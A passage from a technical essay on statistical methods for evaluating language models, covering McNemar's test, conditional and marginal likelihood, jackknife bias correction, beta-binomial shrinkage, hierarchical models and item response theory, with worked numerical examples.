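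χ² = (|n_A − n_B| − 1)²/(n_A + n_B)

which is significant at the 5% level above 3.84. For 60 against 30 it gives 9.3.

The exact version also works for very small tests. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an illustration with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's errors and breaks one correct answer. Nine flips of a fair coin split 8 to 1 or more unevenly in 20 of 512 possible outcomes, or 3.9%. The choice between the exact test and the approximation can matter in close cases. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), one comparison on the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag has a p-value of 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. On Winogrande, another benchmark, two models split their 241 disagreements 121 to 120. Confirming such a small gap would take roughly 2.4 million questions.

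McNemar's test doesn't depend on the Rasch model. The difference between the two average scores is (n_A − n_B)/n, so the averages are equal when n_A = n_B, whatever the relation between ability and difficulty. The Rasch model is needed only to interpret n_A/n_B as one odds ratio for all prompts. The test does require independent prompts. *MameLoshnLM* applies it to individual words, and if a model's errors cluster within sentences, the p-values will be too small.

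Conditioning also works with repeated samples. If each model gives k answers to a prompt, the evaluator conditions on s, the total number of passes among all 2k. The probability that x of those passes are A's is then proportional to

C(k, x) × C(k, s − x) × e^(βx)

Sampling more answers per prompt makes more prompts informative. If two models both have the failure rates of the 1,000-prompt example, they disagree on about 52 prompts when each answers once. When each answers five times, about 148 prompts have at least one pass and one failure. The 800 prompts that never fail remain uninformative.

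### Correcting the bias afterwards

Another approach keeps the prompt parameters and corrects the bias they cause. Fernández-Val and Weidner give a simple rule that this bias is on the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations, which is about 1/R when each prompt has one difficulty parameter and R responses. An analytical correction uses a formula for the leading term of the bias to estimate it and subtract it. A jackknife recomputes the estimate on parts of the data and uses the change to work out the bias.

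Neyman and Scott's variance example shows how the jackknife works. With k scores per prompt, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the noise variance converges to σ²(1 − 1/k). Using only half the answers doubles the bias, so the estimate converges to σ²(1 − 2/k). Therefore

2 × (estimate from all answers) − (average estimate from the two halves)

converges to σ². With four answers per prompt and a true variance of 100, the full estimate converges to 75 and the half estimates to 50, and 2 × 75 − 50 = 100.

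On a single prompt with scores of 70, 90, 80 and 60, the full estimate is 125. There are three ways to split the scores into halves:

| Halves | Average variance within the halves | Jackknife estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 90 and 80, 60 | 100 | 150 |
| 70, 80 and 90, 60 | 125 | 125 |
| 70, 60 and 90, 80 | 25 | 225 |

The three results average 166.7, the same value the usual correction gives (125 × 4/3). In practice, the evaluator would average over many prompts, and a single split of each would be enough to remove the bias.

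The jackknife is exact here because the bias is exactly proportional to 1/k. For the ability gap in a Rasch model, it removes only the leading part. Suppose the true gap between two models is 2 and every prompt lies halfway between them. As prompts are added, the estimates converge to these values:

| Samples from each model per prompt | Joint fit | Joint fit with half-sample jackknife | Conditional fit |
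|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | not available | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.00 |

With two samples from each model, the jackknife turns an estimate that is 40% too high into one that is 20% too low. With four samples, the remaining error is 6%. More prompts would not reduce either of these remaining errors.

The theory has the same limit. *Jackknife and Analytical Bias Reduction for Nonlinear Panel Models* (Hahn and Newey, 2004) studies panels in which the number of units, n, and the number of observations per unit, R, both grow. If they grow at the same rate, the jackknife gives correct confidence intervals and the uncorrected estimate does not. The analytical correction gives correct intervals as long as R grows faster than the cube root of n. This is because the corrected estimate still has a bias of about 1/R², which must be small compared with the standard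 error of about 1/√(nR). MMLU-Pro has 12,257 questions, and the cube root of that is about 23, so a handful of responses per question is unlikely to be enough.

Hahn and Newey's jackknife leaves out one observation at a time. The half-sample (split-panel) version came later, and *Jackknife Inference for Fixed Effects Models* (2026) calls it the default in many applications. *Bias Correction and Inference for Panel Quantile Regression* (2026) recommends it for models of medians and other percentiles, where leaving out one observation at a time fails to remove the leading bias. The half-sample version assumes only that the leading bias is proportional to 1/k and that the distribution of the observations stays the same over time. Repeated samples from an unchanged model should meet the second condition.

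*Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws* (2018) also develops a split-panel jackknife to correct the estimated distribution of unit parameters that are each measured with noise. But the jackknife is unreliable for estimating the share of prompts that can fail, because the bias of the plug-in share isn't proportional to 1/k. In the 1,000-prompt example, where the true share is 20%, the jackknife estimate is 13.1% with four samples per prompt and 20.9% with 16.

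### Equations that tolerate errors in the difficulties

Bias correction repairs the final estimate. Bonhomme and colleagues instead change the equation that produces it, so that errors in the estimated difficulties have less effect. Let π_A and π_B be the predicted pass rates of two models on a prompt, y_A and y_B their actual scores, and v_A and v_B the variances π(1 − π). A first-order version of the equation chooses β so that the sum over prompts of

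[v_B × (y_A − π_A) − v_A × (y_B − π_B)]/(v_A + v_B)

is zero. If the estimated difficulty is too high by a small amount ε, π_A is too low by v_A × ε and π_B by v_B × ε. The two terms in the square brackets then both rise by v_A × v_B × ε, so the errors cancel. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality. For the cancellation to work on average, the evaluator has to estimate the difficulties from separate samples.

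The cancellation holds only for small errors, because v_A and v_B also depend on the difficulty. The remaining bias is proportional to the average of ε², which is about 1/R, the same order as the bias of the joint fit. In their logistic simulation, Bonhomme and colleagues used two of each unit's five observations to estimate its parameter and the other three to estimate the target. The plug-in method overestimated the target, and the first-order equation underestimated it. A second-order equation, which also cancels errors of size ε², removed almost all the bias and performed about as well as the conditional likelihood.

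This similarity arises because each higher order in the logistic model removes one more power of the number of passes from the equation. With R responses per prompt, the number of passes has only R + 1 possible values, so the process ends at order R, and the final equation is the conditional likelihood. With one answer from each of two models, the process ends at the second order. In the Poisson model for counts, the first order removes the unit parameters completely.

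### Differences and invariance

For scores on a continuous scale, subtraction can replace conditioning if a prompt's difficulty adds the same amount to each of its k scores. Zhang shows that basing the likelihood on k − 1 independent contrasts between the scores removes the prompt parameters exactly for any k ≥ 2. The method requires no preliminary estimates of the difficulties, and the noise doesn't have to be normal. In the variance example, using this likelihood means dividing the sum of squares by k − 1 instead of k, which corrects the bias without a separate step.

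Removing the prompt parameters also removes the common level of the scores, which may contain information. With two answers per prompt, the difference between their scores has a symmetric distribution even if the noise is skewed, so an evaluator who kept only the differences could not tell a model that occasionally does much worse than usual from one that occasionally does much better. Zhang shows that a third observation restores this information. In Zhang's simulations of production data, the differences retained between two fifths and nine tenths of the information about a parameter that separates noise from inefficiency.

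The method requires a transformation that changes the prompt parameter without changing the target. Shifting the scores can't do this for pass/fail scores, because adding to a score of 1 gives an impossible score. Marks out of 100 have the same problem near the top of the scale, where scores on an easy prompt have less room to vary.

### The costs of conditioning

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* justifies ignoring agreements on the grounds that they carry no information about a difference. This is true of the odds ratio if the evaluator assumes nothing about the distribution of difficulties, but not of the difference in average scores, which shrinks as the number of agreements grows.

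Conditioning also can't produce a failure rate. With a single model, given s passes in k samples, every arrangement of those passes is equally likely whatever the model's ability, so the conditional likelihood is flat. A defender of conditioning can reply that the plain average already estimates the failure rate, and that an evaluator can report both the average and the conditional estimate from the same table.

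A more serious objection is that the Rasch model may be wrong. Some prompts may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, which would give the log-odds of passing a different slope on each prompt:

log-odds = slope × (ability − difficulty)

Conditioning on the number of passes still removes the difficulty, but the slope remains. Suppose the ability gap is 1 and the slopes are either 0.5 or 2. The conditional estimate of the gap converges to 0.79 if three quarters of the disagreements come from prompts with the low slope, and to 1.49 if three quarters come from prompts with the high slope. The estimate now depends on the choice of prompts, which Rasch wanted to avoid. Truong and Koyejo report that Rasch's followers would discard prompts with unusual slopes, on the grounds that those prompts don't measure the same thing. But discarding prompts can change the mean failure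 rate, so an evaluator who wants that rate should compute it from the full set.

Guessing on multiple-choice questions causes a similar problem. Suppose the example with 60 and 30 disagreements also included 240 questions on which both models guess among four options. The models would disagree on about 90 of these, split evenly, and the estimated odds ratio would fall from 2 to 105/75, or 1.4.

Even when the Rasch model is right and the estimates are "independent of the prompts", their accuracy still depends on which prompts are used. Tutz simulated 100 people answering six items, which is equivalent to 100 prompts and six models. The average error of the conditional estimates was 0.23 when the people's abilities were spread around the middle of the scale and 0.31 when most were high. The second case corresponds to an evaluation with mostly easy prompts, on which the models rarely disagree.

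### Can other models separate ability from difficulty?

Tutz argues that the Rasch model's special status comes from the habit of using maximum likelihood. Suppose the probability of passing is F(ability − difficulty), where F is any known curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1. If we apply the inverse of F to two models' pass rates on a prompt and subtract, the difficulty cancels and leaves the difference in their abilities. The same works for the normal-ogive model, which uses the cumulative normal curve and usually fits data about as well as the Rasch model. Tutz finds it hard to believe that only one of the two should allow fair comparisons.

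The difficulty lies in getting from probabilities to data, since the inverse of F is infinite at scores of 0 and 1. Tutz replaces these scores with values slightly inside the range, such as 0.01 and 0.99. For two models, the estimated gap then becomes

constant × (n_A − n_B)/(n_A + n_B)

and with more models, the method averages over all the pairs. Tutz chooses the constant that makes the fitted model match the data best. In simulations with six items and 100 or 300 people, the estimates were close to the true values for the normal curve, and they were also close for two asymmetric curves with 100 people. When the Rasch model was true, the ordinary conditional estimates were more accurate.

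Bonhomme and colleagues, however, cite a result by Chamberlain that most models of yes-or-no outcomes outside the logistic family have no informative equation that is completely free of the unit parameters. Suppose pass probabilities follow the normal curve and A's ability exceeds B's by 1. On prompts halfway between the two abilities, A wins 83% of the disagreements. On prompts so hard that A passes 2.3% of the time and B 0.13%, A wins 95%. A's share of the disagreements therefore depends on the difficulty of the prompts, and so does any estimate that uses only n_A and n_B, including Tutz's. Tutz's simulations show that the resulting error can be small in practice, but they do not show that it disappears as prompts are added.

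## Treating prompts as draws from a distribution

Conditioning cancels out the prompts' difficulties, but it can't show how failure rates vary from prompt to prompt. The evaluator can instead model that variation by treating the per-prompt rates p_i as random draws from one distribution and estimating that distribution rather than the individual rates. In the 1,000-prompt example, two parameters could replace the 1,000 unknown rates, and adding prompts would add data without adding parameters.

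The approach also uses results from other prompts to improve the estimate for each one. In the example from Tian and colleagues, someone tosses a huge number of coins twice each. Although the coins don't affect how one another land, their combined results show that nearly all of them are fair. A coin that landed heads both times is therefore probably fair too, and 50% is a much better estimate of its heads rate than the observed 100%.

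### The marginal likelihood

Let g be the distribution of the rates. If an evaluator picks a prompt at random and draws k samples, the probability of x failures is

P(X = x) = C(k, x) × ∫ p^x × (1 − p)^(k − x) × g(p) dp

The integral averages the binomial probability over all possible rates, giving more weight to rates that are more common under g. Multiplying these averages over all the prompts gives the marginal likelihood, which no longer contains the individual p_i. The evaluator picks the parameters of g that maximize it.

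The joint fit was inconsistent because each new prompt brought a new parameter. Here the counts are independent draws from a single distribution with a fixed number of parameters, as in ordinary maximum likelihood. The estimate therefore converges as prompts are added, even with only two samples on each, provided that g has the assumed form and that different parameter values give different distributions of counts. The second condition fails with one sample per prompt, because the distribution of counts then depends only on the mean of g.

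In Neyman and Scott's problem, fitting the prompts' means and the noise variance jointly gives only half the true noise variance when each prompt has two scores. An evaluator could instead assume that the prompts' true means follow a normal distribution and maximize the marginal likelihood. With n prompts and k scores per prompt, this applies the usual correction, dividing the within-prompt sum of squares by n(k − 1) instead of nk, as long as the estimated spread of the means is above zero. The noise estimate is consistent even if the means aren't normal, because it uses only differences between scores on the same prompt.

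The marginal likelihood also corrects the comparison of two models, which a penalty could not. Model A alone passed 60 prompts and model B alone passed 30, and the penalised estimate of the odds ratio depended on how many prompts they agreed on. If the evaluator assumes normally distributed difficulties and averages over them, the three parameters left to estimate are the mean and standard deviation of the difficulties and the ability gap β, which are enough to match the observed results exactly. Under the Rasch model, the prompts only A passes are e^β times as numerous as those only B passes, regardless of how difficulties are distributed. The estimated odds ratio is therefore 60/30, or 2, whether the models agree on 110 prompts or 910.

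### The beta-binomial model

Zhang and colleagues leave the shape of g open, which is enough for estimating the mean and its standard error. Estimating individual rates requires more. The most common choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

Its mean is m = α/(α + β) and its variance is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1). When α and β are both small, most rates are close to 0 or 1. The integral in the marginal likelihood then has an exact solution, the beta-binomial distribution:

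P(X = x) = C(k, x) × B(α + x, β + k − x)/B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function that most statistical software can compute.

A beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 2.4 matches the 1,000-prompt example reasonably well. Its mean is 4%, and its standard deviation is 10.5 percentage points, compared with a true value of 11.1. About 71% of the rates drawn from it are below 1%.

Once the evaluator has α and β, each prompt's own results update the distribution. After x failures in k samples, the possible rates for that prompt follow a beta distribution with parameters α + x and β + k − x. The mean of this distribution is

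(α + x)/(α + β + k)

It is as if the evaluator had already seen α failures and β passes on every prompt. With four samples, the estimated failure rate moves from 50% to 32% (2.1/6.5) for a prompt with two failures, and from 0% to 1.5% (0.1/6.5) for a prompt with none.

| Failures in four samples | Prompts | Observed rate | Updated estimate | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 902 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
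| 1 | 56 | 25% | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| 2 | 26 | 50% | 32.3% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 13 | 75% | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 100% | 63.1% | 49.8% |

The last column, which a real evaluator could not see, comes from the true rates in the example. In every row, the updated estimate is closer to that column's value than the observed rate is, even though the true distribution has only three possible rates and is very different from a beta distribution.

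Wang uses an even simpler version, in which α is the model's mean accuracy and β is one minus that accuracy. Wang grouped models of similar accuracy, pooled their answers, and found that the resulting curve closely fitted the accuracies on individual questions in MATH500 and SWE-bench Verified. Because α + β is always 1 in this version, exactly half of the total variance must lie between prompts. That can't be right for every evaluation, since the between-prompt share of 0.744 in the coding data of Zhou and colleagues implies a sum of 0.34, and the 1,000-prompt example implies a sum of 2.1.

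### Shrinkage and Stein's result

The updated estimate is a weighted average of the prompt's observed rate and the mean of all prompts:

w × observed rate + (1 − w) × m, where w = k/(k + α + β)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the mean. The weight w is the reliability of the observed rates (R in the correction for correlations), and it approaches 1 as samples are added. In the example, w is 0.62 with four samples, and shrinkage reduces the average squared error of the per-prompt estimates by about a third, from 0.0065 to 0.0043.

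Charles Stein discovered in 1955 that shrinkage can improve estimates even of unrelated quantities. Suppose we measure at least three unknown numbers once each, with normal errors of known size. Stein showed that another estimator has a smaller expected total squared error than using each measurement as the estimate of its own number, whatever the true values are. Tian and colleagues explain that this estimator can work by moving the measurements towards their average. They describe learning the distribution of rates and then using it to correct each observed rate as an analogue of Stein's method. Stein's guarantee is for normal measurements and does not apply to pass/fail scores.

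Stein's guarantee covers only the total error, so individual estimates can get worse. The 800 safe prompts in the example had perfect estimates of zero, and shrinkage raises them to 1.5%. The 50 prompts that fail half the time have observed failure rates averaging 50%, but shrinkage lowers that average to 32%. A developer who wants to know how bad the worst prompts are would therefore underestimate their failure rate.

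Shrinkage can change the order of the prompts, but only if they have different numbers of samples. A prompt with one failure in one sample has an observed failure rate of 100%, and one with 8 failures in 20 samples has a rate of 40%. Their shrunken rates are 31% and 36%, so the second prompt is now the more worrying one.

### Estimates of the rates and estimates of their spread

Shrunken rates are better estimates of individual rates, but a histogram of them is too narrow. In the example, with four samples per prompt:

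| | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 0.0189 | 13.7 points |
| True rates | 0.0124 | 11.1 points |
| Shrunken rates | 0.0072 | 8.5 points |

Observed rates vary more than the true rates because they include sampling noise, while shrunken rates vary less because each is an average over the rates that a prompt could plausibly have. The variance of the true rates is the variance of these averages plus the uncertainty that remains about each prompt. As a result, only 1.6% of prompts have a shrunken rate above 40%, although 5% have a true rate that high. An evaluator who wants the spread, or the share of prompts above a threshold, should calculate it from the fitted distribution g, not from the shrunken rates.

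### A fixed prior for every question

Bayes@N, which Hariri and colleagues propose in place of pass@m, also combines each question's results with a beta distribution, but it gives every question the same uniform prior (α = β = 1) instead of estimating the prior from the data. This prior treats all rates as equally likely in advance. For answers with more than two grades, the method uses the equivalent prior over several categories. It then averages the updated estimates over the questions.

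With pass/fail grades, this average is

(k × plain average + 1)/(k + 2)

Hariri and colleagues prove that, for models with the same number of samples, the Bayes@N score always rises with the plain average, so both methods rank the models in the same order. The plain average therefore also converges faster than pass@m. If the numbers of samples differ, the two rankings can differ. For example, a model that fails 4% of the time in four samples per prompt gets an estimated failure rate of 19.3%, while one that fails 10% of the time in 20 samples per prompt gets 13.6% and appears safer.

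The estimated rates are biased when k is small. In the example, the estimate of 19.3% would have a 95% interval of about 18.4% to 20.2%, although the true mean is 4%. Adding prompts would only narrow the interval around 19.3%. Hariri and colleagues cite Bowyer and colleagues' finding that uniform priors perform well in small tests. But in the simple case, Bowyer and colleagues put one uniform prior on the model's overall rate, which is like adding two imaginary answers to the whole test. Bayes@N adds two imaginary answers to every question, or 2,000 in the example, half of them failures.

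Hariri and colleagues also allow the prior to include earlier results, such as a previous model's. This could reduce the pull towards 50%, but it would pull the new model's score towards the old model's.

### Estimating the distribution without assuming a shape

An evaluator can also maximise the marginal likelihood over every possible distribution of rates between 0 and 1. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues study this estimator in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*. It needs only the number of prompts with each failure count from 0 to k. Finding the maximum is a convex optimisation problem, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

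Tian and colleagues instead match the first k moments, which they estimate by counting subsets of samples. They lay a fine grid of rates between 0 and 1 and use linear programming to find the shares of prompts at the grid points that best reproduce those moments.

With error again measured as the average distance the rates would have to move, Tian and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of their method is at most

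π/k + a term of order 3^k × k × log(k)/√n

The second term vanishes as prompts are added, leaving an error of order 1/k. Their lower bound for any method is 1/(4k), so only the constant can be improved. Observed rates are worse, since their error can be of order 1/√k however many prompts there are. Going from four to 16 samples per prompt would roughly halve an error of order 1/√k, but cut an error of order 1/k to a quarter.

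The factor 3^k becomes a problem as k grows, because high moments are hard to estimate. Vinayak and colleagues show that moment matching loses its guarantee once k is large compared with log(n), which is about 7 for 1,000 prompts. Maximum likelihood has the same error of order 1/k while k is small compared with log(n). For larger k, its error is of order 1/√(k × log(n)), which is also the best possible. They prove the result for larger k up to roughly k = n^(2/9) and expect it to hold up to about n^(2/3).

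These theorems describe how errors shrink, but their bounds are too loose to use as error bars. With four samples, π/k alone is 0.79, and no error can exceed 1.

An estimate with a small error on this measure can still have a large error on another target. Suppose that 92.9% of prompts fail 0.94% of the time, 7.1% fail 43% of the time and about one in 1,500 always fails. With four samples per prompt, this population produces the same distribution of counts as the 1,000-prompt example. The failure rates in the two populations differ by only 3 percentage points on average, but every prompt in this population can fail, compared with only 20% in the 1,000-prompt example.

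### Runs that agree more often than expected

The beta distribution is also useful when several models answer the same prompts. A Rasch model uses each model's ability and each prompt's difficulty to predict one pass rate per model-prompt pair. If that prediction were exact, the number of passes in k runs would be binomial. Real results are often overdispersed, meaning they vary more than a binomial distribution predicts, with too many pairs that always pass or always fail.

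Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, handle this by adding one parameter, κ. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, write out a version of the model:

log-odds of p_ij = overall level + ability of model i − difficulty of prompt j

passes_ij ~ beta-binomial with α = κ × p_ij and β = κ × (1 − p_ij)

The correlation between two runs of the same combination is 1/(κ + 1), so a small κ means repeated runs usually agree. (Simecek and colleagues say the opposite in one sentence, but their results fit this reading.) The number of passes in k runs has 1 + (k − 1)/(κ + 1) times the binomial variance, or 2.5 times with κ = 1 and four runs.

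Buran and Čadek applied their model to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. The extra parameter markedly improved the fit on both. It hardly changed the ranking of the agents (the rank correlation was at least 0.995), but the results showed that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty. Simecek and colleagues tested how often ten language models rediscovered 95 known software vulnerabilities, with four runs in each of two settings. They compared statistical models by the log probability each gave to results left out of the fit. The beta-binomial model's log probability was 155 higher than the binomial model's, with a standard error of 21 on the difference.

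Overdispersion of this kind can arise even when repeated runs are independent. Suppose a model's knowledge of a particular library lets it find a vulnerability that its ability score would not predict. Its runs on that prompt could be independent and still agree more often than the Rasch model predicts, because the predicted success rate is wrong. The beta-binomial model is equally consistent with dependent runs and with a wrong predicted rate. An evaluator who looks at one model and gives every prompt its own p_i can still treat the runs as independent coin tosses.

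### HiBayES and nested levels

The UK AI Security Institute has built a software package for statistical models with several levels, such as prompts within subjects and subjects within broader domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the package with three examples. At each level, the model shrinks the estimates for individual groups towards the estimate for the level above. The method is Bayesian, so the analyst sets a prior for the overall mean and for the spread at each level, and the software draws many sets of parameter values that are plausible given the data.

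The most demanding example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models ten times on each task, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, and collected 11,650 results. On most tasks, the models either passed or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model predicted the data better than a binomial one, and the researchers recommend it for tests of agents. They also found that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini on tasks of every difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium ones.

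In another example, a hierarchical model changes the quantity being estimated as well as the estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Averaging all the answers gives 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues prefer the overall estimate from their hierarchical model, which lies midway between the two domain accuracies. But an evaluator could get about 66% by averaging the two domain scores. Whether 66% or 78% is the right figure depends on how much coding the users will do, which can't be determined by a statistical model.

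The prior matters more when data are scarce. In this example, the prior gives only about a 5% chance that the spread between domains exceeds 0.2 in log-odds, but the two domains differ by about 1.8. Thousands of answers easily outweigh the prior, but with ten answers per domain, it would make the two estimates almost equal. Luettgau and colleagues argue that stating a prior openly lets other researchers criticise it, and they recommend checking what results it implies before using any data. This check is especially important for small evaluations, which they designed the method for.

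A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. A strong prior limits the influence of the data, so it makes estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

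### Prompts that resemble one another

All these methods assume that prompts are independent draws, at least within a group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when prompts come from the same subject or source. If the test doesn't label such groups, an evaluator can try to infer them from the prompts' text. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists.

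One method clusters the prompts by the similarity of their embeddings. It assumes that all prompts in a cluster share one success rate, with a uniform prior. The number of clusters is unknown and has a prior centred on about half the number of prompts. The method averages over the possible numbers of clusters, weighting each by how well it fits the scores. The overall estimate is the unweighted average of the cluster rates.

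Llewellyn and colleagues tested this on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that probes language models for vulnerabilities. They ran each set 25 times on two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Their method reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignore clusters. They also estimated that counting every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

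The reduction in error applies to predictions for individual held-out prompts. It shows that similar prompts have similar success rates, but not that the overall average became up to 73% more accurate. The overall average also measures something different, because ten near-copies of a prompt now count as one. On one set of attacks, the plain averages were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, while the cluster averages were 26% and 24%. Most of the gap between the models therefore came from a few large groups of similar prompts. If real attackers also favour those prompts, the plain average is the better estimate.

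The new intervals also need careful interpretation. Having fewer independent prompts should increase the uncertainty about other attacks of the same kind, but the main version of the method gave narrower intervals than the ordinary ones in all eight comparisons. For Mamba on the same attacks, the interval narrowed from 22–40% to 24–28%. The narrower interval describes the average over the clusters in the test and leaves out the uncertainty from having drawn these clusters and not others.

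### When the distribution is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the true distribution of rates, and assuming a wrong one biases the results. For example, one baseline in the comparison by Llewellyn and colleagues gives every prompt its own uniform prior, as Bayes@N does. On attacks that try to make a model recommend software packages that don't exist, Mamba's plain average was 4%, but this baseline gave 7%, with an interval of 6% to 9%. That is close to the 7.4% that the Bayes@N formula gives, (25 × 0.04 + 1)/27, so the prior biased the estimate even with 25 samples per prompt.

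Estimating the distribution from the data avoids most of this bias for some targets but not for others. Suppose an evaluator fits a beta-binomial model to a very large number of prompts like those in the 1,000-prompt example, with four samples each. The estimates converge to α = 0.081 and β = 1.95, and the fitted distribution then gives these answers:

| Target | True value | Fitted beta |
|---|---|---|
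| Mean failure rate | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Standard deviation of the rates | 11.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Prompts that fail more than 25% of the time | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Prompts that fail more than 40% of the time | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Prompts that fail more than 60% of the time | 0% | 1.0% |
| Prompts that can fail at all | 20% | 100% |

The mean and the spread are nearly right because they depend only on the first two moments, which can be estimated from four samples per prompt. An evaluator can also estimate both without assuming a distribution, as a check. The assumed shape matters more for the shares of prompts above a threshold, because they depend on details about which the counts give little information. The share of prompts that can fail is determined entirely by the assumption, since a beta distribution has no prompts with a failure rate of exactly zero. Predictions for many more attempts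 than the evaluator made are sensitive to the assumption for the same reason.

A good fit doesn't rule out these errors. For 1,000 prompts, the fitted beta predicts that 901 will have no failures, 59 will have one, 24 will have two, 11 will have three and 4 will have four. The true distribution produces 902, 56, 26, 13 and 3 on average. A standard goodness-of-fit test would usually find no significant difference. Adding a separate parameter for the share of prompts with a rate of zero would not solve the problem, because its value would depend on how many very small rates the rest of the distribution contains.

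The choice between a binomial and a beta-binomial model can matter even more. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tests both on repeated verdicts by AI judges. Both models estimated the judges' error rates from the verdicts alone, and the researchers compared the estimates with human labels. The binomial model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, with a median shortfall of 0.31. On one of the two data sets, its intervals were about a twelfth as wide as those of the beta-binomial model. The beta-binomial model had a smaller median error of 0.13, but on the harder data set its intervals contained the true rate of false acceptances in only 57% of settings. Allowing for correlated verdicts made the estimates much more accurate, but the judges' actual errors still didn't follow the assumed distribution.

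An evaluator can fit a second distribution, such as a normal distribution of log-odds, to the same counts to see which results depend on the assumed shape. If both distributions fit about equally well but give different estimates of a target, the difference comes from the assumptions, and only more samples per prompt can show which estimate is closer.

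## Estimating a latent ability from responses to items

A model's average score and its distribution of failure rates both depend on the prompts in the test. Psychometricians use latent abilities to meet Rasch's requirement that comparisons shouldn't depend on the choice of items. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases where this matters for AI. Hospitals that can't share patient data have to test models on different questions, and security testers who adapt their attacks to each model give every model a different test.

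Truong and colleagues compared average scores with Rasch abilities on 22 datasets with results for 172 models. They scored a model on 50 random questions and then predicted its answers to another 50. They judged the predictions by AUC, the chance that a question the model passed had a higher predicted pass rate than one it failed. Rasch abilities, combined with the questions' difficulties, reached an AUC of 0.78, and average scores reached 0.50. Average scores always get 0.50 on this measure because they predict the same pass rate for every question. In a more informative experiment, they scored a model on 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each, using difficulties estimated without that model's answers. The average score was often far from its value on the full dataset, while the estimated abilities stayed around theirs.

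The other argument for the psychometric approach is that some items provide more information about a model's ability than others. A question that every model answers correctly can't distinguish between them, and a vague question may do so only weakly.

### The two-parameter model

The two-parameter model is the Rasch model with a separate slope for every item:

log-odds that model m passes item i = a_i × (θ_m − b_i)

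Here θ_m is model m's ability, b_i is item i's difficulty and a_i is its discrimination. On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, models with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5 pass 27% and 73% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, they pass 44% and 56% of the time, so results on the item are much weaker evidence of which model is better.

Suppose we know a_i and b_i and want to estimate θ. Write y_i for the answer (1 for a pass) and p_i for the predicted pass rate. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is then a_i × (y_i − p_i) for each item. The variance of this derivative is the item's information:

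information = a_i² × p_i(1 − p_i)

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information. In the Rasch model every a_i is 1, so an item's information is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an item that the evaluated model passes half the time and 0.0099 for one that it passes 99% of the time, so it takes about 25 of the easier items to give as much information as one of the harder ones.

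An adaptive test chooses each question to give the most information at the current estimate of ability. In a simulation with 200 artificial test-takers, Truong and colleagues found that adaptive selection reached their target reliability with 53% fewer questions on average than random selection. The simulated answers came from the same statistical model that the method assumes, so real savings may be smaller.

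The maximum-likelihood ability is the value of θ at which the derivatives sum to zero:

Σ a_i × y_i = Σ a_i × p_i

The answers enter only through the left side, where each pass adds a_i points. In the Rasch model each pass adds one point, so the total number of passes is sufficient. Difficulty does not affect the points in either case, so among models that answered the same items, passing a hard item adds no more than passing an easy one with the same discrimination. The factor p(1 − p) helps an evaluator choose items, but it doesn't change how many points a pass adds.

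### Equal averages and different abilities

Suppose a test has ten items with a discrimination of 2 and ten with a discrimination of 0.5, all with difficulty 0. Models A and B each pass 12 of the 20.

| | Passes on the ten sharp items | Passes on the ten blunt items | Average | Weighted points | Two-parameter ability | Rasch ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 4 | 60% | 18 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
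| Model B | 4 | 8 | 60% | 12 | −0.05 | 0.41 |

The two-parameter model ranks A higher because A did better on the items that separate models well. But the gap of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.47, so it could easily be due to chance.

If the two rankings still disagreed with many more items, that would be evidence against the two-parameter model. When all discriminations are positive, the more able model has the higher pass rate on every item and therefore the higher expected average. The two rankings should then agree as items are added. If A kept the same pass rates on 2,000 items, its estimated ability would still be 0.57, which implies a pass rate of 57% on the blunt items, but A would have passed only 40% of them. The sharp and blunt items would then seem to measure different things, and the weights would determine which counts more.

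When the model does hold, weighting makes the estimate more precise. In this test, the unweighted total keeps about 74% of the information about an ability near zero, so it needs about 36% more items to be as precise as the weighted score. But weighting requires the evaluator to estimate the discriminations. Truong and colleagues found that the two-parameter model predicted answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because they had too few models to estimate the extra parameters well.

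### Difficulties from earlier models, from text and from pass rates

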